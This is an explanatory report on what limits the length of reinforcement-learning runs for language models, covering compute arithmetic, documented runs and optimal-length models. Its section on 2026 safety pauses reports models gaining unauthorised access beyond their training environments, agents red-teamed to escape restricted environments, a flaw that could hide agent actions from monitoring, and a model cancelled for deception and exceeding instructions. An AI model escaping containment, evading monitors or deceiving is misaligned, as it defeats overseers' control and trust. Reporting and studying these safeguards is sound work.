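# Limits on training time for reinforcement learning of language models

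## What is a training run, and what could limit its length?

Training a large language model means setting its weights, the billions of numbers in a neural network that determine what text it produces. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In a later phase, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) credits RL with the rapid improvement of models that reason step by step, write software and use tools.

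Developers therefore want to do more RL, which takes either more chips running at once or more time. Chips cost money, and their supply is limited. Time may be harder to obtain, because some steps of RL have to wait for others, and a model trained for two years is the product of two-year-old methods. Whether these constraints set a practical limit on the length of training is an open question, and forecasts of AI capability depend in part on the answer.

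### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

During pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text supplies the right answer for every token immediately, so feedback is dense and the chips can process millions of tokens in parallel. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such run in unusual detail, for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The main phase of pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens in about 44 days, in batches of 8 million tokens. That is one change to the weights, or update, roughly every six seconds, including time lost to crashes.

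Updates in RL can take far longer, as an example of one cycle shows. Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of dates in mixed formats and returns them in order, and the developer has a dozen tests for it. The training software draws a batch of perhaps a hundred tasks, including this one, and the model makes several complete attempts at each. One attempt, from the prompt to the score, is called a rollout. Patel and AJ say the number of rollouts per question ranges from a few to hundreds; this example uses eight. In each rollout, the model reasons about the problem, writes code, perhaps runs it and reads the error messages, and submits an answer. A separate program runs every answer against the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. Three of the eight answers pass all the tests and score 1, and the rest score 0.

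The software then updates the model's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The average score for the date function is 3/8, or 0.375. In the simplest version, the algorithm subtracts this average from each rollout's score, which gives 0.625 for a pass and −0.375 for a failure. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the passing rollouts more probable and those of the failing rollouts less probable. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every difference would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task. The machines that generate rollouts then load the new weights, and the cycle repeats with another batch.

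The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a working loop of this kind. Collectors stream finished rollouts into a buffer, the trainer computes updates from batches in the buffer, and the new weights go back to the generating machines. An answer that the checker cannot score earns zero, but if the checker itself is down, the system tries again so that the model doesn't learn from zeros caused by the outage.

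All this takes wall-clock time, meaning elapsed time, not chip-hours or operations performed. The tests on the date function would finish in seconds, but other tasks are slower. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), where the model practises machine-learning engineering, a training step took 97.0 minutes on average when the trainer waited for every job in the batch, and 50.8 minutes when it used groups of rollouts as they finished. At those rates, a thousand steps would take 67 days and 35 days, respectively. Even the shorter step is about 500 times as long as Olmo 3's six seconds, though the comparison is loose because the two systems differ in almost everything.

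### Compute, money and time

Developers and analysts measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that chips perform. Four factors give the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × wall-clock time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve, after delays in memory and in the network between them. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, applies the formula to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, on its methods page, *Estimation*. ImageGPT's developers reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying that by 86,400 seconds in a day, a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, and *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla,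 Heim and colleagues, recommends assuming 30% for language models. Ettinger and colleagues measured about 41% while pretraining their 32-billion-weight model.

Longer runs have contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimated that for leading models since 2018, training time grew by a median of 1.53 times a year, the number of chips by 1.69 times and the speed of each chip by 1.41 times. Total training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. The two chip factors alone multiply to about 2.4, so compute would grow considerably more slowly if runs stopped getting longer, unless developers bought chips faster to compensate.

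Chips and days are interchangeable in the formula, so a cap on the budget limits their product but, unlike a cap on duration, not the number of days. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, runs at 40% utilisation and rents for $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100. Ten thousand such chips running for 100 days would cost $48 million and perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with no deadline could get the same computation for the same money by renting 1,000 chips for 1,000 days or 100,000 chips for ten days.

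Suppose instead that money is plentiful but the run must end within 100 days. With 100,000 chips, the developer gets 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for $480 million. With a million chips, it gets ten times the compute at ten times the cost. With enough money, a cap on duration limits compute only when the world runs short of chips, or when the work consists of steps that must be done in sequence, so that extra chips would sit idle.

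Four things could keep a run from growing longer or from benefiting from the extra time. First, the developer may run out of money or of chips to rent. Second, past a certain length, a run produces a worse model than one that starts later, with better chips and methods, and ends by the same deadline. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* recounts how Epoch AI turned this idea into a formal model in August 2022. Third, every run has a minimum serial time, the shortest wall-clock time it can take with any number of chips, because some steps must wait for others. Fourth, returns may flatten, as in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), where scores follow S-shaped curves that approach a performance ceiling as RL compute grows.

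Unlike the other factors, minimum serial time by itself makes runs longer. It becomes a limit only when there is a deadline. If each update takes an hour and must wait for the one before, a run can fit at most 2,400 updates into 100 days, regardless of budget.

### What counts as one run

The length of a training run depends on which stages are counted. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed from the start of training Olmo 3 to the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-weight reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days. The remaining nine went to post-training, which consisted of imitating worked examples, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL. The last RL runs took about five days, including at least one lost to unstable machines.

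After launching Olmo 3 in November 2025, Ai2 resumed the RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, going over the same set of tasks again, according to the 12 December update to its *Olmo 3* announcement. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, gained more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The run could reasonably be said to have lasted 5 days (the original RL alone), 26 (with the extension), 56 (with pretraining but not the extension) or 77 (with both).

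The extension also shows that a long run need not be expensive. It lengthened the whole effort by more than a third, but running 224 chips for 21 days takes only about 113,000 chip-hours. That is about 8% of the 1.4 million chip-hours behind the team's cost estimate of $2.75 million for the first 56 days.

Developers can resume training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. They save checkpoints mainly to recover from crashes, but they can also restart from one after a week or a year. Patel and AJ point out that OpenAI made o1, its first reasoning model, by applying RL to its existing model GPT-4o, and that DeepSeek released a new version of R1 after further RL on the old one. A single release may also involve several stages of RL. Patel and AJ write that Alibaba's Qwen developers began with a stage on fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, then ran a much larger one across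 more than 20 domains. Failed and parallel attempts also make training time harder to count. For the imitation phase alone, the Olmo team trained four candidates at the same time with different settings, which took four times the compute of one candidate but no extra calendar time.

Epoch AI includes a pretrained base model's compute in the total for any model that builds on it, but records the compute of later finetuning in a separate column. This is reasonable for a database of compute, but it does not settle how to measure a run's duration, because months may have passed between pretraining and later training.

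From here on, a training run means one continuous effort to produce a model's weights, including both pretraining and the RL that follows it unless stated otherwise. A restart after a crash is part of the same run. RL that begins long after pretraining, on a base model already in use, is a separate run, and only the RL counts toward its length. Olmo 3.1 is a borderline case, but Ai2 resumed the same RL run within about a day of the launch, so 77 days is probably the better figure for it.

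How a training run is defined matters for the argument about ceilings. A developer that doesn't want a two-year run can train a base model for three months, release it, and keep improving it with RL while customers use it. A limit on single runs would then constrain total training much less than it appears to, though the developer would still depend on an ageing base model.

### Dwarkesh Patel's question

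In April 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, offered $20,000 in prizes for short essays on a few big questions. The first question in his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* is about the expectation, common a couple of years earlier, that progress would slow as developers relied more on RL. He gives two reasons for that expectation.

One possible limit is that longer tasks provide less feedback for the same amount of compute. As tasks lengthen, the model has to do "many days' worth of work" before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so, as Patel puts it, "the reward signal / FLOP goes down". In the date function example, the score is a single pass or fail at the end of a rollout. If a harder task needs a rollout with ten times as many tokens and still ends in one pass or fail, the developer uses at least ten times the compute for the same amount of feedback. Patel is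 describing "a naive policy gradient world", where training makes whole successful attempts more likely without working out which steps helped, and developers may not be training their models this way.

His other reason is that the early gains came from growth in RL compute that cannot continue. RL compute rose by many orders of magnitude from GPT-4 through o1 to the later reasoning model o3, which was possible because it started from very little. Patel and AJ observed in June 2025 that laboratories were still spending much less on RL than on pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL compute is affordable while RL is a small part of the total cost, but once it is a large part, another tenfold increase makes the total cost nearly ten times larger and requires a similar increase in chips and data centres.

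Yet progress seemed to Patel to have stayed fast, and perhaps to be speeding up. He asks what the old intuition missed.

Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, offers three possible answers. First, laboratories may be getting far more out of each FLOP, mainly by fixing mistakes. He gives the secondhand example of an early GPT-4 run that added up many small numbers in a format that was not precise enough. Second, people may be poor judges of how fast models improve once the models approach their own level. Third, much of what looks like intelligence may be something easier to instil, such as the persistence to finish a tedious task. The efficiency explanation is plausible, but Goedecke offers no measurement of it. His doubt about whether anyone can judge the pace is hard to reconcile with measurements he cites from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.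 He takes them to show that models handle increasingly complex tasks and that the trend is accelerating.

Goedecke's restatement of the puzzle also says that training will take longer because harder tasks need more FLOP to train on. This follows from the compute formula only if the number of chips and their efficiency stay fixed. With enough additional chips, a run that needed ten times the compute could finish in the same time, provided that individual rollouts do not take too long.

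Patel's two grounds therefore need separate answers. The falling signal per FLOP is a learning problem, and depends on how much a model can learn from one long attempt and how much wall-clock time that attempt takes. The end of the easy increases in RL compute is a supply problem involving budgets, factories and power. A method that extracted feedback from every step of a week-long task would not increase the supply of chips. Similarly, the task would still take a week on a cluster ten times the size.

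## How long do frontier training runs last, and what ends them?

Training runs for frontier language models have been getting longer. Epoch AI defines these models as those among the five largest by training compute when they came out, and its database had training times for 38 of them released since 2020. It regressed the logarithm of training time on publication date and found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), or doubled about every two years.

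Epoch AI projects that training runs will reach 8.6 months, its estimate of the longest run worth doing, around May 2027. With run length growing by a factor of 1.4 each year, this implies a typical length of about six months for a frontier model published in May 2026 and a little over four months for one published in May 2025. Both figures are rough because the 90% interval for the May 2027 date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

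The sample leaves out models whose training time nobody could estimate, so it probably over-represents the more open developers. Most of the period it covers came before reasoning models such as o1, so the trend mainly describes pretraining. None of the nine pieces from April to November 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page updates the estimate. They cover chips, data centres, spending and the capacity to serve users.

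### Documented RL runs

Closed laboratories publish almost nothing about the length of their RL runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company was holding back its largest planned frontier RL run, but did not give the number of chips, updates or days. The usable figures come from developers that release model weights and from academic work.

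Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues give one of the fuller accounts in *INTELLECT-3*. Their company, Prime Intellect, started from a base model by the Chinese developer Z.ai that has 106 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for each token. For RL they used 60 machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, with 44 machines generating rollouts and 16 computing updates. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 rollouts, and took about 25 minutes. The published score curves extend to about 600 updates, which implies a run of roughly ten days and 120,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip).

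The generating machines loaded new weights partway through their rollouts and then continued them. The run would have taken more than twice as long if the machines had finished their rollouts before loading the weights.

Imitation training, RL and the trial runs for both occupied a cluster of 512 GPUs for two months, or about 740,000 GPU-hours. The ten-day final RL run used about a sixth of that.

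The table compares this run with others that have published figures. ScaleRL is the training method from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The paper also quotes the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor of R1. The Olmo row covers only the 21-day extension described earlier. The days and GPU-hours for INTELLECT-3 and the GPU-hours for Olmo were calculated from the other figures.

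| RL run | Chips | GPU-hours | Days | Updates | Length limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | H800 | 100,000 | – | – | – |
| INTELLECT-3 | 480 H200 | about 120,000 | about 10 | about 600 | 65,536 |
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | GB200 | 100,000 | – | 7,400 | 16,384 (default) |
| ScaleRL, Llama 4 Scout | GB200 | 50,000 | – | 7,100 | 16,384 (default) |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, extension | 224 | about 113,000 | 21 | – | – |

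Four of the five runs used between 100,000 and 120,000 GPU-hours, but they made very different numbers of updates. INTELLECT-3 used about 200 GPU-hours per update, and the smaller ScaleRL model used about 13.5. INTELLECT-3 is the larger model, and each of its updates used over five times as many rollouts as ScaleRL's default, with a length limit four times as high. At 25 minutes each, 7,400 updates would take 128 days.

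The missing entries for days can't be worked out from the GPU-hours, because the number of chips is missing too.

All these runs are small by frontier standards. A developer that ran 100,000 chips for 90 days would use 216 million GPU-hours, about 1,800 times as many as INTELLECT-3's RL run. The table gives a fair idea of how long an update can take, but a frontier RL run could be much longer than any run listed.

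### RL's share of chip-time

RL took up little of the chip time behind the early reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL training used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. The share of compute that went to RL can't be calculated from these multiples because the starting amounts are unknown.

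RL's share of a run also depends on whether it is measured in GPU-time or FLOP. During pretraining, a chip processes many tokens of existing text in parallel. During a rollout, the model writes one token at a time, and the chips must read the weights from memory again for each token. They can use each read for many rollouts at once, but each rollout needs its own memory, and the chips are still idle much of the time, waiting for data. A given chip therefore usually performs fewer FLOP in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining.

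Prices give a rough idea of the gap. Reading a prompt resembles pretraining, while writing an answer resembles a rollout. For Grok 3 and Grok 4, xAI charged five times as much per output token as per input token. If prices are proportional to the GPU-time each token takes, chips perform about a fifth as many FLOP per hour when writing as when reading. Prices also reflect profit margins and competition, so the true ratio could be quite different.

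Suppose a developer spends three months on pretraining and three on RL, using 100,000 chips each time. At the peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, pretraining performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. RL, at a fifth of that rate, performs about 6.2 × 10²⁵. RL then accounts for half of the GPU-time but only 17% of the FLOP. A claim that a laboratory spends "as much on RL as on pretraining" could therefore mean either equal GPU-time or equal FLOP.

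Newer hardware should narrow the gap. An eight-chip H200 machine has 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, which is too little for some large models with many rollouts in progress. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips that have about 13 terabytes in total, so it can hold a large model and still work on many rollouts at once.

### What ends a run

A run may end while the model is still improving. Senghaas and colleagues tested INTELLECT-3 every 15 updates on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. The scores were generally still rising at the end, and the team expected them to keep rising with further training. Some of the gains were only a few percentage points, so the curves can't show how much improvement remained. Olmo 3.1 is better evidence, because Ai2 continued the run after the launch and the scores rose. The ScaleRL curves address whether such gains eventually flatten.

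Release dates are a likely reason to stop a training run early. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled it because the model was too often deceptive and exceeded its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi complained that the release cycle had become too fast and suggested that Anthropic could hold back its next large models because it was ahead. His suggestion assumes that competitors set the pace, which is plausible, but no laboratory has said that it cut a particular run short because of a rival's launch.

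Work on an underlying model can continue past a release date. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that OpenAI hoped to do more RL on the base model behind the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some runs end because training breaks down. The machines that generate rollouts and those that compute updates run different software, so the same weights can assign different probabilities to the same token. The training algorithm uses the ratio of these probabilities to correct for differences between the model that generated a rollout and the one being updated. If the ratio is far from 1, the correction can distort the update. Senghaas and colleagues found that this mismatch could crash a run several days in. To prevent this, they ignored any token whose ratio fell below 0.5 or rose above 5, and discarded whole rollouts that contained a token with an extremely low ratio. In an early trial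 of a different algorithm, GSPO, the model's reward collapsed partway through.

Such failures are expensive because a short test may miss them. The ScaleRL researchers stopped their first comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some designs became unstable beyond that point, and they gave longer runs only to designs that had proved stable. A developer planning a run many times longer than any before it can't be sure the same settings will remain stable. The developer can go back to a checkpoint after a collapse, but must also change the method if the algorithm caused the collapse.

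A run can also use up its tasks. When every rollout on a task succeeds, the model learns nothing more from it, as the date function example showed. Prime Intellect therefore removed any task with a perfect pass rate from the pool. Its mathematics, programming, science, logic and web-research sets contained about 73,000 problems. 600 updates with 256 tasks each require about 154,000 draws, or roughly two per problem, not counting the separate software-engineering tasks.

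The ScaleRL experiments reused problems more heavily. At the default of 48 tasks per update, 7,400 updates would go through the 52,000 training problems about seven times. Repeating a problem can still help while the model fails some attempts at it, but a developer that wants a much longer run needs new or harder tasks.

Finally, a laboratory may end a run because its chips could earn more serving customers. Generating rollouts is the same kind of work as answering customers, so an RL run competes with paying users for chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. In November, it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. As long as demand grows faster than the capacity to meet it, each extra week of RL costs a laboratory more in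 lost sales. This is a reason to expect shorter runs, but there is no public record of a laboratory ending one to free chips for customers.

### Pauses for safety in 2026

Safety became another reason to stop in 2026, when OpenAI twice halted parts of its training after its models gained unauthorised access to systems outside their training or testing environments.

After the first incident, in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This affected RL directly, because a model that practises programming has to run its code. OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened the isolation of its training systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that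 this run restarted on 28 August, but that OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The second pause began in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both RL training and internal use of its frontier models restarted that day.

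The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If both had interrupted the same four-month run, it would have taken about a fifth longer with no additional updates. If the release date had been fixed, OpenAI would have lost those days of training instead. It is unclear whether any run went through both pauses, and OpenAI could use some of the idle chips for other work, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

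Some of the new safeguards also make training slower or more expensive even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model to produce output) that it covered. In INTELLECT-3's setup, 44 of the 60 machines ran inference. If OpenAI divides its chips similarly, monitoring would add about 15% to the compute of an RL run. The developer would have to buy more chips, accept a longer run or train less.

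Monitoring alerts can also stop a run at short notice. OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Longer runs have more time to trigger such alerts, though most interruptions from false alarms should be short.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes the proposed review. A colleague writes a report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training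 pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI would also prepare to pause all affected runs at once if a newly discovered flaw undermined the safety case.

That last provision could matter most for long runs. A safety case that is sound in the first month may no longer hold in the sixth, because the model becomes more capable and researchers keep finding flaws in the systems that contain it. In October, The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

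OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. OpenAI had also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access, which limits the tasks available for RL. For example, INTELLECT-3 practised web research with a live search engine, but a developer following OpenAI's rule would need a stored copy of the web or a simulation.

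A laboratory that pauses alone risks falling behind, so long or repeated pauses are hard to sustain. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by the company, reports that OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds, where every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. It did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

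## Why would waiting and starting later beat training for longer?

Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that starts a run later can get more out of each day of training, but has fewer days left before the deadline. In December 1999, University of Arizona astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing speed available at a given price doubled every 18 months. They found that a calculation should start at once if it would take less than 26 months on current machines, and that a longer one would finish sooner if its owners waited before buying a computer. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months should start after a year's wait. The newer machine would need 26 months, so the work would finish about three months earlier than if it had started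 immediately.

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied similar reasoning to AI. They assumed a fixed deadline and asked which start date would give the most compute by then. The time from that start date to the deadline is the opportunity-cost limit.

### Deriving the best length

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish training by time T. It buys all its chips when the run starts, at time S, and uses them until T. The performance that a dollar buys grows exponentially:

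H(t) = H₀e^(gt)

H₀ is the performance per dollar at time zero, and g is the growth rate per year. To get g from a yearly factor, take the natural logarithm: chips that improve by a factor of 1.35 a year have g = ln 1.35, or about 0.30. A dollar spent at time S buys performance H(S), which the developer uses for T − S years. The compute per dollar by the deadline is therefore

F = H(S) × (T − S)

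Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. F is largest where its derivative with respect to S is zero:

H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

H(S) is never zero, so the bracket must be zero, which makes the best run length, L = T − S, equal to 1/g. This length doesn't depend on the deadline, so if the deadline moves back a year, the best start date does too.

Sevilla and colleagues set g at 0.281, based on an earlier estimate that the cost-effectiveness of chips doubled every 2.46 years. At that rate, cost-effectiveness rises by about 2.3% a month. With six years left, waiting a month uses up 1.4% of the remaining time, so waiting gains more than it loses. With one year left, a month is 8.3% of the remaining time, so the developer should have started long before. The gain and the loss are equal when 1/0.281, or about 3.6, years remain.

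The original report illustrates this with a $1 billion budget, a 2030 deadline and chips that gave 6.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar in 2022. On those assumptions, and ignoring idle time, a run that started in 2022 would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the deadline. A run that started in mid-2026, near the best date, would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸, and one that started in 2029 would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸.

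A training run that misses the best length by a moderate amount still gets most of the maximum compute. In this model, a run of length L gets a fraction gL × e^(1 − gL) of that maximum, which is 82% for a run half as long as the best one, 74% for a run twice as long, and 41% for a run three times as long. A developer that overshoots the best length by a few months therefore loses almost no compute.

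### Software progress and growing budgets

Training methods improve over time, as chips do. If a run keeps the methods it started with, this progress adds to the reward for waiting, and the best length becomes 1 divided by the sum of the growth rates for chips and methods. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used a measurement from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a growth rate of 0.541 a year. Adding the 0.281 for chips gives 0.822, which reduces the best length to 1.2 years.

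Spending on large training runs had also been rising about 2.8-fold a year, far faster than chips were improving. A developer that buys all its chips on the first day therefore has reason to wait for a larger budget as well as better chips. This cuts the best length for a training run to 9.1 months without software progress and 6.5 months with it.

But a developer can also buy chips partway through a run: it can save a checkpoint, add the chips and carry on. Money that arrives in March then buys the chips available in March, whether the run starts in January or March. Waiting helps only the money already in hand, which would buy better chips later. The growth of the budget therefore drops out of the formula, and the best length returns to 1/0.281, or 3.6 years.

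This result holds only if software stands still. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a case to the original report in which the developer can add chips during the run but keeps the methods it started with. If h, s and i are the growth rates of chip performance per dollar, software and investment, the best length L satisfies

(1 + s/(i + h)) × hL + (s × i/(i + h)²) × (e^((i + h)L) − 1) = 1

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but solving it numerically with the 2022 rates gives 10.2 months. Growing budgets shorten the run again because much of the compute now comes from chips that arrive late. A developer that starts later still gets those chips and uses them with better methods. It gives up only the early period, when it would have had relatively few chips.

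With corrections made since 2022, the full set of cases is as follows.

| What improves over time | Can the developer add chips mid-run? | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips, software and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, software and budget | No | 6.5 months |

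The report's headline of "less than 14-15 months" comes from the case with only chips and software. Its conclusion still gives 1.2 to 3.6 years for developers that can add chips, but the case from May 2026 lowers the bottom of that range to 10.2 months.

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI updated the case with chips and software in 2025. It estimated that software was improving by a factor of 3 a year (interval 2 to 6) and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.35 a year (interval 1.25 to 1.47). The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the best training length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Nearly all the change since 2022 comes from the higher estimate of software progress.

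Training runs are on course to reach that limit around May 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a November 2026 figure of 5-fold annual growth in training compute. If runs stopped getting longer once they reached the limit, that growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers built clusters faster or spread each run over several clusters.

The 2025 update leaves out growing budgets, reasoning that developers can add newly acquired chips mid-run with some engineering effort. The May 2026 equation undermines that reason, because budgets still matter in it when software improves. With the 2025 rates for chips and software and the 2022 figure of 1.03 for investment growth, the equation gives a best training length of about 6.6 months. This estimate is calculated from Epoch AI's numbers, but Epoch AI has not published it.

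More recent rates make little further difference. *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. If software still improves 3-fold a year, the simple formula gives a limit of 8.0 months. The May 2026 equation gives about 6.1 months, if budgets grow about as fast as training costs. If the trend in duration has continued, typical frontier runs in 2026 last about six months, so by that equation developers have already reached the limit.

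### How fast does software improve?

All these figures depend heavily on the rate of software progress, which is hard to measure. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which matches Epoch AI's interval, but others have estimated rates well outside it.

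Some of the higher estimates come from comparing the capabilities of released models with the compute used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about 6-fold a year. For models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, its central estimate is 9-fold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a similar method but looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute.

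At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models), add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The blogger acknowledges having no experience of training language models, and partly guessed the total.

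The table shows what each rate would imply under the simple formula, with chips improving by a factor of 1.35 a year.

| Source | Software progress per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithm only | 1.3× | 21 months |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 update | 3× | 8.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6× | 5.7 months |
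| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier of algorithmic quality | 9× | 4.8 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60× | 2.7 months |

The case for waiting depends on how much better a frontier developer's own run would be if it started a few months later, and not all of the estimates measure that. The 60-fold figure is a poor guide, and likely too high, because it measures how efficiently developers can match an existing capability. A developer that is catching up can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, but the developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy. The 30% figure is probably too low, since it leaves out better data and methods for handling long texts.

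Software may also improve much less evenly than the formula assumes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains up to 2023 to two changes. The move from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest comes from correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute by current standards, ten years of algorithmic progress might give only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over the same period.

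If most of the progress comes from rare breakthroughs, a developer that waits six months will usually gain much less than the average rate suggests, and occasionally far more. Because it can't know which in advance, it has less reason to wait than the formula implies. Sevilla and colleagues conclude the opposite, that uncertainty should make developers prefer short runs, because investors who are unsure about the future avoid tying up money in long projects. Both could be right, because a developer might reasonably start now and plan to stop early if something better comes along.

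### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

In 2023, a participant in a mentorship programme run by Epoch AI researchers and a Harvard student group tested the model against past training runs. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* started with a dataset of 746 runs, but most had no recorded duration, and only 95 remained after filtering. The longest, from 2019, took six months (4,320 hours).

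That was longer than the strictest limit the author tested, 5.4 months, which allowed for progress in chips, software and budgets. The author concluded that the data had falsified that limit and were consistent with the others. But if the best length is 5.4 months, a run that overshoots it by less than three weeks would lose only about 0.6% of the achievable compute, so a single such run is weak evidence against even the strictest limit.

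There is stronger evidence that the model doesn't describe how developers behave. If developers were waiting for better chips, they would presumably buy the best ones available when they started. Yet the average run used chips that were 2.54 years old, which roughly halved the performance per dollar. The pattern was similar among runs longer than 100 hours and among those with more than 10²⁰ FLOP. The model would also predict that longer runs use less cost-effective chips than shorter runs from the same year, but this was true only in 2016, for which there were four data points.

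The author also found that longer runs got more compute per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers were not choosing the most efficient length. The inference is fair, but it doesn't count against the limit itself. The model predicts the same pattern for any run shorter than the best length, and every run in the dataset was far shorter than the 3.6 years that hardware progress alone would justify. Part of the correlation is also automatic, because compute per dollar is speed per dollar multiplied by duration.

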